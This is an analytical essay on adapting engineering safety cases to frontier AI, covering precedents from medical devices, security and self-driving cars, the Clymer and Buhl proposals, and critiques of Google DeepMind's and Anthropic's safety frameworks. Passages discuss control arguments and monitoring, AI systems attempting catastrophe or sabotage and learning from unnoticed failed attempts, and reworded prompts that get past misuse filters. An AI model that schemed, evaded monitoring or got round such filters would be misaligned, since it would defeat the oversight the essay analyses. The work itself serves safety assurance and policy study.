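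The difference between accidental failure and deliberate attack is larger in software. If a program fails on one input in a billion and its users send it a million inputs a year, it will fail by accident about once in a thousand years. An attacker who discovers an input that triggers the failure can send it to every copy of the program the same day. A backup computer running the same program would fail on that input too. Unlike mechanical wear, attackers also adapt to what defenders do.

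Safety engineers have never relied entirely on failure rates. Software design faults do not appear at random, so the FAA's guidelines for airliner software set objectives for its development instead of failure rates. Safety cases have also dealt with deliberate acts before. The FDA's list of things that can go wrong with a pump includes intentional security breaches and patients at home who tamper with the settings to change their dose.

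A security case keeps the claims, arguments and evidence of a safety case but covers threats and weaknesses as well as failures. It also has to describe the attacker. A claim might be, for example, that a skilled person with a month to spare and no inside help could not read a hospital's records. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, can then provide evidence for or against the claim. The claim is only as good as the description of the attacker, and it needs to be reviewed whenever attackers get better tools, which is not true of a safety case for a bridge.

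Security engineers already had ways of evaluating products. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory tests a product against a document that lists the threats the product must resist and the assumptions made about its surroundings. The scheme covers, under other names, much of what safety engineers mean by operating context and independent assessment.

In 2011, Rob Alexander, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of the University of York examined whether security engineers should adopt the safety case. They found "significant differences between safety and [traditional] security" and "practical challenges in moving to security cases", as quoted by Feakins and colleagues. But they did not think the differences insurmountable, and they saw security cases as compatible with how evaluators already worked. They had little evidence to draw on, because security engineers had written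 guidance and run some promising trials but had not used the method widely.

Feakins and colleagues cite these findings against AI researchers who write of a "national security safety case", because safety and security cases have historically been separate, especially in defence. This is a fair objection to treating the two as the same, but a less persuasive objection to structured arguments about attackers, which Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly favoured.

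### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars brought the safety case closer to modern AI because they rely on machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples instead of writing out every rule. Nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian, but developers can limit where and when the car drives. Engineers call the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work its operational design domain, which includes roads, speeds, weather and time of day. For a robotaxi, the domain might be the streets of one city district, at up to 35 miles an hour, without snow.

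A self-driving car's operational design domain is part of its operating context, which also includes passengers, maintenance staff and the people who respond to the car's requests for help. Defining the domain makes the safety claim narrower and easier to test. It also creates a new hazard, because conditions can move outside the domain during a journey, for example when snow starts to fall. The car then has to detect that it is leaving its domain and stop somewhere safe.

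UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a self-driving vehicle. It does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles. Much of the standard lists what the safety case must address, including other road users, sensors, machine learning, data links, maintenance and the engineers' software tools. Some entries are mandatory, and a company can leave out some others if it gives a reason. As with the FDA's tables, engineers are supposed to use the lists as reminders and then go beyond them.

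An omission from such a list can be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. American accident investigators later found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed in such places. UL 4600 did not yet exist, and a list cannot guarantee that engineers will think hard about each entry. But engineers who had to consider pedestrians in a safety case would find it hard to overlook those who cross away from crossings.

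Under UL 4600, the company audits its own safety case and an independent assessor then checks it. The assessor must be independent of the people who built the vehicle and wrote the argument, but does not have to work for a regulator or another company. These rules are stricter than DCB0129's, although Rushby's worry about safety cases that nobody outside the company reads would still apply.

Field data matter because no company can test a car enough beforehand. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. A self-driving car with the same death rate would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of driving 300 million miles without a death. A company would therefore have to drive 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. A hundred cars covering 100,000 miles a year each would need 30 years, and engineers would have changed the software many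 times by then.

UL 4600 deals with this by tying measurements to particular claims, so that engineers can find out sooner if one is wrong. If a company claims in its safety case that its car almost never loses track of a cyclist, it has to count how often that happens. A count above the stated limit shows that the claim is false, even if no cyclist has been hurt, and the engineers must then revise the car or the argument. The Nimrod safety case had no such check on its claim about fuel leaks.

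The AMLAS method, from the University of York, covers the part of the system that learns. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, use it for models with one specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians or recommending a treatment. AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which start from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle:

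- Engineers define what the learning component has to do, and in what setting.
- They turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component. "Stop for people on a crossing" might become "detect a person at 50 metres, in rain, with no more than a stated number of misses".
- They justify the choice of data. Training pictures that include no wheelchair users would be a gap in the argument as well as in the data.
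- They train the model and explain their choices.
- They verify it on data that its developers have not used.
- They install it in the vehicle and check that it still meets its requirements there.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument for the vehicle's safety case. A high test score is weak evidence of safety unless engineers can trace the test to a way someone could be hurt.

Neither method has settled whether self-driving cars are safe. UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States, and serious accidents have continued since its publication. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver's car knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over as a safety measure with her trapped underneath, which made her injuries worse. Cruise suspended its robotaxi service soon afterwards.

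### Which precedents fit a general-purpose model

The table compares the transfers with the four elements that safety engineers look for.

| Transfer | Hazard analysis | Operating context | Independent assessment | Accountable sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: FDA infusion pumps | Kept, with an added argument that it is complete | Kept; includes users, setting and network | FDA reviewers | FDA decides on clearance; no British-style duty holder |
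| Health: DCB0129 | Kept, for harm to patients only | Divided between manufacturer and user | Weak; NHS England reviews some suppliers | Registered clinician signs, but top management is accountable |
| Security: security cases | Changed to include threats and weaknesses | Kept, with a description of the attacker | Laboratories, under schemes such as the Common Criteria | No common rule |
| Autonomy: UL 4600 | Kept, with long lists of prompts | Kept; includes the operational design domain | Required, but can be in-house | Mostly left to the company |
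| Autonomy: AMLAS | Starts from the analysis of the whole system | One stated purpose and setting | Separate test data; review left to the wider safety case | Left to the wider safety case |

All three fields kept some form of hazard analysis and operating context when they adopted the safety case, so an AI company cannot cite them as precedents for leaving either out. These precedents give less support to critics who insist on outside reviewers and a personally accountable signatory, because established standards differ widely on both.

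The pumps and cars are good precedents for a product that uses a general-purpose model to do one job, such as a program that writes up a doctor's notes. Engineers can say who will use it and how a mistake could reach a patient. AMLAS also shows that a safety case can include a component that learns from data. None of this is easy to apply to the model on its own. AMLAS derives requirements from a purpose, and a general-purpose model has thousands of purposes. Habli and colleagues give general-purpose models a separate argument rather than extending AMLAS to cover them. That argument uses evidence from capability evaluations, outside audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and they connect it to the safety case for the system in which the model runs.

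Hazard lists are also harder to compile for AI. The FDA had 56,000 reports to learn from, and every pump did much the same thing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that new prompts or further training can change its behaviour. They conclude that traditional methods are not enough on their own, which is a reason to add to hazard analysis rather than drop it.

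England's division of the work may be the most useful precedent. An AI company could write a safety case for its model with stated users, safeguards and limits, and tell its customers which remaining risks they need to control. Each customer would then write a safety case for its own use. This arrangement would fail if the company changed the model without warning. Lee and colleagues note that this can happen when a product depends on someone else's model. It would also fail if customers didn't do their part, as most NHS organisations seem not to have done.

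Security cases are the closest precedent for arguing about deliberate misuse, such as a criminal asking a model for help with a cyberattack. They allow a company to argue that its safeguards would stop the kind of attacker it describes, without estimating how often one will appear. But they have the shortest record of use, so a company that relies on this precedent can claim only that the method is plausible.

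## The first proposals for frontier AI safety cases in 2024, and an early exchange with a practitioner

Two papers applied the safety case to frontier AI in 2024. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out in *Safety Cases* how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, explained how companies and regulators could use such arguments to make decisions.

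Other researchers and the drafters of a California bill had already asked developers for evidence of safety, but Clymer and colleagues complained that nobody had specified what that evidence should be. They borrowed the safety case from British industry, along with GSN for diagramming the argument, but limited it to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, for example 0.1%, so a model that treated job applicants unfairly could still pass.

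They drew the boundary of the system more widely, to include the models, the other software and the people who keep them safe, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. This resembles the approach of an engineer who wants the safety case for the hospital's oxygen alarm to include the nurses and the cylinders.

### Six steps

Suppose a company wants to let 1,000 members of the public try a chatbot. Clymer and colleagues would have it work through six steps:

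1. Define the system and the decision. The company describes its models, software, staff and procedures, and states who will get access and how.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" is too vague to check, so the company replaces it with narrower claims. One might be that the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy, will not leave its servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting. If the company assumes that thieves cannot steal the weights, it might hire auditors to try.
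4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one copy of the chatbot and the program that monitors it.
5. Assess the risk from each subsystem acting alone.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems acting together. Copies that are harmless singly might pool what they know, or a malicious prompt might spread from one to the next like a computer virus.

These steps were modeled on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each component could fail and what would happen if it did.

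In the fifth step, Clymer and colleagues reject calculating the overall probability of a catastrophe as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where each of n subsystems has an independent probability p of causing one. With 1,000 subsystems and a probability of one in 10,000 each, that formula gives about 9.5%. One reason they reject it is that a developer who caught one system trying to cause a catastrophe would not leave the others running. If the developer would shut everything down, a catastrophe happens only when an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. For independent attempts, the probability of this is P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)].

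Suppose 1% of attempts would succeed, the developer would catch 49%, and the other 50% would fail unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught is then 1/50, or 2%. To meet an overall threshold of 0.1%, the developer would also have to show that the probability of any serious attempt is below 5%.

The formula wrongly treats attempts as independent, since an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards. The first calculation for the oxygen alarm had the same weakness, because it ignored the power cut that could disable both the plant and the box. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds. This makes the estimate more cautious, but someone still has to decide how much practice is enough.

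### Four kinds of argument

The company also has to say why a subsystem is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible reasons into four kinds, which they illustrate by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is a baby. The model could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The model might be capable of causing the catastrophe, but monitoring, isolation or other measures prevent it.
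- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The model could cause the catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe. AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for the system.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. Buhl and colleagues likewise expected early safety cases to rely on inability, since companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities.

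To make an inability argument, a red team, whose job is to find ways to misuse or break the system, lists the strategies someone could use to cause the catastrophe. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the team designs a safer proxy task, such as correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about weapons development. Engineers then train the model on human demonstrations of the task, in case it has an ability it did not show at first. If the model still fails, the company argues that it could not carry out the strategy either.

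That conclusion depends on the red team having thought of the right strategies. Clymer and colleagues accept that the team will miss some, and ask the company to show that the team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be. As a margin of safety, they also want the model to fail at easier versions of the task, because users may later improve its performance by connecting it to other software.

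Clymer and his co-authors acknowledged that much work remained. They rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. Capability evaluations scored well on strength but badly on usefulness with such systems, because a model that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. When a reader objected online that almost none of the arguments were strong, Clymer replied that the ratings showed the most an argument could achieve.

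Clymer and colleagues also cite Leveson's concern that reviewers of safety cases may overlook what an argument leaves out, and they borrow the term "risk case" from Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the safety case, but Clymer and colleagues use the term for a second document, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. A regulator would then hear both sides, as if at a trial. This answers Leveson better than asking authors to doubt their own work, because the people looking for flaws have no conclusion to protect. It would take a lot of expert effort, though, because they want at least as much to go into the risk case as into the safety case.

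### Safe for anyone with an account

Buhl and colleagues stay closer to the British definition but replace "acceptably safe" with "safe enough". Their safety case has four components: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives that define "safe enough", the arguments, and the evidence.

They sketch an example in which anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope covers this setup and how the company trained the model. It also allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and for some further training, after which the company must write a new safety case. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The company argues that the model stays within several capability limits, and offers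 test results, red-team reports and expert opinion as evidence.

No capability evaluation can measure a probability of one in ten million. The hospital could estimate the risk from its oxygen alarm because it had records of how often the pressure and the box failed, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes. The example therefore depends on the judgement that a model below the limits poses a risk below the objective. Buhl and colleagues accept such substitutes in early safety cases, as long as the company justifies the limits and shows that the model is within them. They do not claim that their sketch would be sound as a real safety case.

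The two papers also show how unsettled the objective was. If the period in Clymer's example is one year, a threshold of 0.1% is 10,000 times as lenient as one in ten million, for harms of roughly the same size. Neither figure is a recommendation.

The larger departure from engineering practice is in the operating context, which Buhl and colleagues define broadly as the setting in which people use the model, especially who can use it and how. They hold that a safety case for frontier AI need not be restricted to one use. The context will often be a widespread deployment, with many people using the model for whatever they like.

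Their reasons are partly practical, since companies already release models this way. They also argue that, where safety can be assured, a broad scope benefits society as well as the companies, because people can use the model for more good purposes. A safety case limited to summarising contracts would be easier to write, but it would not cover a student who uses the same model to learn chemistry.

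They concede that it is virtually impossible to assess every way such a system could cause harm, and that the problem may get worse as models become more capable. Companies may therefore have to fall back on safety cases for specific applications, unless methods of assessing and reducing risk improve enough to support the broad claim.

Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge the case against the whole project. Critics had charged that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and a bad one is hard to detect. Buhl and colleagues warn that if nobody deals with the weaknesses in methods and review, the conclusions could be unreliable and biased, and people could rely on them too much. They recommend writing safety cases anyway, since practice will improve the methods, but not relying on the results until the methods are more robust. The second part of that advice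 may be hard to follow, because a company that has paid for an experimental safety case and has a model ready to sell has good reason to treat the case as approval.

Their proposals on review are also weaker than many safety engineers would like. They want companies to promise not to release future models until a safety case has passed internal review, with separate teams to write and assess it. They hope a mature system will include outside review, but they would not delay safety cases until it exists. UL 4600 also allows in-house reviewers for self-driving cars, but the competitive pressure on AI companies to release models quickly makes the arrangement harder to trust.

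### A practitioner objects

Clymer (2024) announced the March paper in *New report*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 20 March, and readers discussed the paper there and on LessWrong, a related site. One commenter, who had published research on assurance cases, was glad to see AI safety researchers take up the method and thought most of the paper's arguments were defensible, but raised two objections.

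The first was that the paper read as though hardly anyone had studied safety cases for AI. Engineers had written many, usually for practical work on drones or self-driving cars. The commenter named groups at the University of York, NASA and the University of Waterloo, and a research programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Clymer agreed that the paper should have had a section on this work, and explained that the paper had focused on AI systems that were about a year old or did not exist yet.

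The second objection was to the complaint that nobody had spelled out what evidence developers should provide. The commenter thought there was a good reason for that. Engineers assure each system against its own hazards, which they usually find with a HAZOP or a similar method. Different AI systems have different hazards, so nobody can list the requirements for all of them in advance.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) as a structured examination of a planned or existing process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or make the process inefficient. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. A team that includes the designer, a user and someone who will maintain the equipment divides the design into sections and states what each section is meant to do. For each section, they use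 a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", to identify ways it could depart from that intention. They then ask what could cause each departure, what harm would follow and whether the existing safeguards are enough. The study can take about 40 meetings for a medium-sized chemical plant.

At the hospital, one section would be the pipe that carries oxygen to the ward at a set pressure. The team would think of leaks and power cuts when they considered "less pressure", and the alarm is there to catch those. "Other than oxygen" would help them find a new hazard, which is that an engineer might connect the pipe to the wrong gas after a repair. Patients would then breathe the wrong gas, but the alarm would stay silent because the pressure would be normal. Testing the alarm would not reveal this hazard, because the alarm would be working correctly.

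The method also works for some uses of a language model, such as an airline chatbot meant to tell passengers about refunds. Using "other than", a team might ask whether the chatbot could invent a refund rule, and using "more", whether it could reveal another passenger's booking. But the team could not begin with a language model that had no stated use, because there would be no intention to depart from. Leveson's STPA is an alternative.

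### Nuclear fission and nuclear power stations

Clymer replied that some industries do have detailed general guidance on how to analyse hazards and assess safety cases. Clymer cited the Safety Assessment Principles for British nuclear facilities, which the paper had recommended as a model for AI, but knew of nothing like them for advanced AI agents.

The commenter distinguished technologies in the abstract, such as nuclear fission and large language models, from technologies deployed for a purpose, such as a nuclear power station and a language model used for customer service. In the commenter's experience, safety cases apply almost entirely to deployed technologies, and the nuclear principles are about facilities, so it was no surprise that the document Clymer wanted did not exist. The commenter added that there were plenty of standards for narrower uses of AI, including UL 4600. Clymer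 said that this made sense and thanked the commenter for the references.

The exchange was friendly, and Clymer conceded more than the argument required. The commenter was right that the nuclear principles do not set requirements for fission in general. But they apply to many different facilities before anyone has analysed a particular one, so general guidance and specific hazard analysis can coexist. Similarly, the FDA was able to name four broad hazards for every infusion pump and tell manufacturers to look for the rest, because infusion pumps all have much the same job.

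The distinction also weakens the paper's appeal to the nuclear principles more than its method. The first of the method's six steps requires the developer to state what it will release, to whom and in what setting, so nobody could complete that step for language models in general. Feakins and colleagues later criticized this approach to AI safety cases more broadly, drawing on established methods of safety assurance.

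### Does a public chatbot have a job?

The commenter's two examples leave out the products that matter most to AI companies. A general-purpose chatbot is more specific than "large language models" but less specific than customer service. A coding agent, which writes and runs programs, has a clearer job, but its users may be making a game or control software for a pump.

The best argument for treating both as deployed starts with the fact that the company chooses the model version, the users, the tools the model can operate, the filters and the monitoring. It can change any of these or withdraw the product. A nuclear power station's customers also use its electricity for thousands of purposes, and the station still has a safety case.

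OpenAI's own staff have treated a coding model in this way. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) analysed Codex, an early model that wrote programs from English instructions. The researchers examined Codex as part of a service that took requests from the public, and considered what might happen when inexperienced programmers used it. They could look for hazards without knowing what each customer was building.

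Critics first object that the comparison with electricity is flawed, because a power station's safety case is mainly about accidents at the station, whereas much of the harm from a chatbot would come from what people do with its answers. A paragraph about drug doses may be useful to a pharmacist but fatal to a parent who misreads it. Safety engineers hold that hazards arise in the settings where people use the answers, and the company doesn't see those settings. "Answer whatever anyone asks" describes how the product works, but gives a HAZOP team very little to measure a departure against.

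The work on Codex also shows how hard the analysis becomes. Khlaaf and colleagues started by evaluating what the model could do, because the hazards and failures of such models were often poorly understood. An earlier paper on the model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), includes a hazard analysis based on the models' own properties and states that it does not fully describe a product's safety features. Even so, Codex was comparatively easy to analyze because it had been trained for one kind of work.

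The better answer is that both products count as deployed, but that deployment doesn't entitle the company to call them safe for every use. For a coding agent, the company can state an intention, such as changing the files the user asked it to change, and look for departures from it, such as deleting other files or sending a password to a stranger. For a chatbot, the company can examine hazards that do not depend much on the user's purpose, such as the theft of the weights. It cannot examine uses in the pharmacy and the kitchen in the same way, so it would have to leave them out of its claim or rely on someone closer to them to write another safety case.

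The case that an open-ended context might be manageable is strongest for catastrophic risks. If a model is too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon, it makes no difference whether the user is a student or a terrorist, and the company does not have to list the model's uses. This is an inability argument, which is meant to hold in any realistic setting and so suits a product with no fixed purpose.

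That convenience ends once a model could help with a weapon. The company then has to argue that its controls would stop people who try to use the model that way, and the argument depends on who has access, what the monitoring catches and how quickly staff respond. Both Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. expected models to reach that point. A developer that had used inability arguments to avoid describing its operating context would then have to describe it for the first time, for a more dangerous model.

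## Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, and the charge of "safety revisionism"

AI companies had meanwhile begun to promise similar arguments in their own policies, usually called safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and limit the dangers of its most advanced models. By October 2024, Buhl and colleagues counted 16 companies that had committed to publishing a framework and four that had done so. They distinguish a framework, which covers a whole company, from a safety case, which covers one system. They argue that showing a developer followed its framework is not enough for a safety case, which must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

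In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. By this they meant replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, which makes it easier to bring AI into military use. Their main examples were the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the AI industry, and Khlaaf was the first author of the hazard analysis of Codex.

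### What the two companies had written

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, relies on "critical capability levels". Each describes the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, such as by enabling an amateur to carry out a severe cyberattack. The company tests its models regularly and draws on a graded list of safeguards when one approaches a critical level. One grade, "Safety case with red team validation", is meant to keep the number of incidents below a preset limit. Khlaaf and West object to the first sentence of its description, "A robustness target is set based on a safety case". In the next sentence, Google DeepMind adds that it will release the model only after showing that the safeguards meet the target.

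The company had already dropped this wording when the criticism appeared. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in force from 4 February, once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, staff develop and test safeguards and write up the assessment as a safety case. The company defines this as an "assessable argument" showing how it has reduced severe risks to an appropriate level. A corporate governance body must find the argument adequate before general release, and staff revise it afterwards as they learn more. For the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control, Google DeepMind planned to argue either that the model was incapable of doing so, as in its later published case on scheming, or that automated monitoring would catch it.

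Anthropic (2023) used the phrase "affirmative case" in the closing pages of its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where it offered "early thoughts" about a level of capability that no model had reached. The company guessed that it would need enough progress in safety research to argue that its models would not, on their own initiative, undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It warned that its ideas about such levels were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version".

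By the time Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March, the guess had become a commitment. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would write an affirmative case. This would identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and explain how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

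Khlaaf and West therefore criticised wording that had already been replaced, which in Anthropic's case was 19 months old. They should have quoted the versions in force, which answer some but not all of their objections.

### The current versions

Google DeepMind later made safety cases a regular part of its release process. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes safety case reviews before the external launch of any model that has reached a relevant critical level. The company extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such a model could do harm before its external release.

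The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes an assessment of residual risk the main document and supplements it with a safety case when a model reaches a critical level. An internal governance function decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since a new model would then add little risk.

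A hospital could not defend a faulty oxygen alarm by pointing to a worse one at another hospital. Comparing a model with those of other companies makes more sense for misuse, because a criminal whom one company turns away can go to another. The FDA also judges an infusion pump against pumps already on sale. But a series of such comparisons sets no fixed limit on risk. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic refused to use other companies' models as an excuse, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom".

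Anthropic has since changed its approach as well. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would require an affirmative case (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that showing this was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy.

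Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain thresholds. For example, a developer whose models have wide access to sensitive systems should argue that those models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation and describes the state of its models in published risk reports. However, it does not commit to following all its recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

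### A threshold, a target and the evidence

Khlaaf and West object first to the order of steps in Google DeepMind's 2024 sentence. A society decides how much risk it will tolerate, which sets a threshold, and a safety case then shows that a particular system meets it. If the safety case set the threshold, its writers would also choose the standard for judging it.

They give safety integrity levels as an example of a threshold. Engineers use these levels to specify how reliably a protective device must work when needed. The first three columns below give the levels as Khlaaf and West list them. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials that would support the weakest claim at each level with 95% confidence.

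| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the device reduces risk | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

Suppose a boiler overheats about once a year and explodes unless a valve cuts off the gas. If a regulator decides that one explosion in 5,000 years is tolerable, the valve may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That is a failure probability of 0.02%, which calls for a level 3 valve. If the boiler overheated only once in ten years, the valve's failure probability could be 0.2%, and a level 2 valve would be enough.

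The engineers now need evidence for the 0.02% figure. If the valve fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.02%, this chance drops to 5% after about 15,000 tests, so 15,000 tests without a failure would support the figure with 95% confidence. If the valve failed once, they would need about 23,700 tests in total.

The tests also have to be representative. Operating a new valve 15,000 times in a clean workshop is weak evidence about a ten-year-old valve in a damp cellar. Engineers rarely have that many realistic trials, so they also calculate the probability of failure from the design and from failure records. Such a calculation shows that the hospital's oxygen alarm, which is tested daily, is out of action about 0.03% of the time, which is also in the range for level 3.

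In the example, the regulator's 5,000 years is a judgement about what people should have to put up with, and the 0.02% follows from that judgement and the number of demands. The test results and the reasoning about them belong in the safety case.

Google DeepMind's "robustness target" most resembles the 0.02%. It is a requirement for the safeguards that the company would derive from the danger of the capability and the setting of the release. Engineers routinely derive such requirements during the risk analysis for a safety case, so deriving one is not revisionism. The company also promised to test the safeguards against the target before release, which is the order Khlaaf and West want. The sentence is badly written, so their reading is possible, but it is not the most natural one.

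Their criticism of what was missing is stronger. Google DeepMind gave no equivalent of the boiler regulator's figure of 5,000 years. It promised to keep incidents below "a prespecified amount" but did not explain who would specify the amount or what would justify it. The later versions make the role of the safety case clearer, but they still refer to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level instead of giving a number.

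Khlaaf and West also complain that the frameworks never define words such as "catastrophe". This is partly wrong, because Anthropic's 2023 policy described a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. But Anthropic did not say how improbable such an event would have to be. Without a probability, the claim that a model "will not" cause a catastrophe is too strong for any number of tests to establish.

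### Attackers and events without a record

Safety integrity levels are meant for accidental failures, and they could suit some AI systems. If a company sells a coding agent that must ask before deleting a file, engineers can count how often the agent has to make that choice, collect thousands of typical tasks and record the failures.

A filter that stops a chatbot from helping people make biological weapons is different. Running 15,000 test questions would be cheap, but 15,000 rewordings of the same trick are closer to one independent trial than to 15,000. Attackers would also reuse any wording that worked.

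The number of demands on the filter is also unknown. If a filter fails 0.02% of the time, it lets through an average of one serious attempt every 5,000 years at one attempt a year, but two every year at 10,000 attempts a year. A weak filter could also attract more attempts once people hear that it can be beaten.

Safeguards are harder to validate when a catastrophe must be very rare. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues aimed for a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. If there were one serious attempt a year, and every success caused a catastrophe, the safeguards would have to fail on fewer than 0.00001% of attempts. That is a hundred times stricter than the upper end of level 4, and supporting it would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure. A company could combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates, but it would have to show that no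 single trick defeats them all.

Khlaaf and West want developers to quantify the risk they consider tolerable, so that others can verify the argument. For deliberate misuse, nobody can honestly give a figure that precise. A regulator could instead set a public threshold by requiring safeguards to withstand a stated kind of attacker for a stated time, as in a security case. Anthropic moves in this direction when it recommends that, for the most dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to get round a model's restrictions reliably. "Unlikely" is still vague, but an independent team could at least try to get round them. Whether or not the threshold is a number, it needs to be set before anyone judges the argument.

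### Who decides what is tolerable

Khlaaf and West trace the principle that the public should set thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, and who helped pioneer the calculation of accident probabilities. Starr held that risk analysis combines scientific questions, such as how a reactor could fail and how often, with questions of public policy, such as how much danger people should accept. In his view, the technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimates, and letting experts also make the decision is a sign of an autocratic society.

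The policy questions are difficult because people do not simply add up harm. Under what Starr called an individual value system, each further day of disability is worse than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. A societal value system gives more weight to the total effect on the community. Starr observed that democracies mix the two, while autocracies and military organisations lean towards the societal one because they aim to preserve the regime. Testing a reactor or an AI model cannot determine the right mixture.

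Khlaaf and West conclude that AI companies are taking over decisions that do not belong to them, including how many deaths are acceptable. They say that companies justify this by citing an arms race with China, and that a country that lets technologists make such decisions adopts the autocratic habits it claims to be resisting. This last claim is weak, because a private company that sets its own release standard when no law sets one differs from a state that excludes its citizens from the decision, even if the citizens have no say in either case.

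Starr's own practice was also less strict than the principle. In 1981 Starr, a technologist, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, but others were free to reject that number. Under ALARP, a duty holder likewise makes the first judgement, and an inspector can disagree with it. A company may therefore reasonably propose a threshold. It becomes a problem when the company also applies the threshold and judges the result, and under Google DeepMind's current framework all three steps can happen inside Google.

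Defenders of the frameworks can answer that there is no agreed public threshold for companies to adopt. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted in a comparison of company frameworks that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West accept this, but they partly blame governments for the lack of consensus and expect that reaching one could take years or decades.

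The disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. Buhl and colleagues would have each company state an objective and defend it in the safety case. Critics would find an objective such as "one in ten million a year" much easier to dispute than "acceptable". This would be a good interim arrangement if companies followed it. Google DeepMind instead explains that the science is still developing, that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that it has to balance safety with innovation. These caveats are honest, but they make it more important for someone outside the company to check its judgement.

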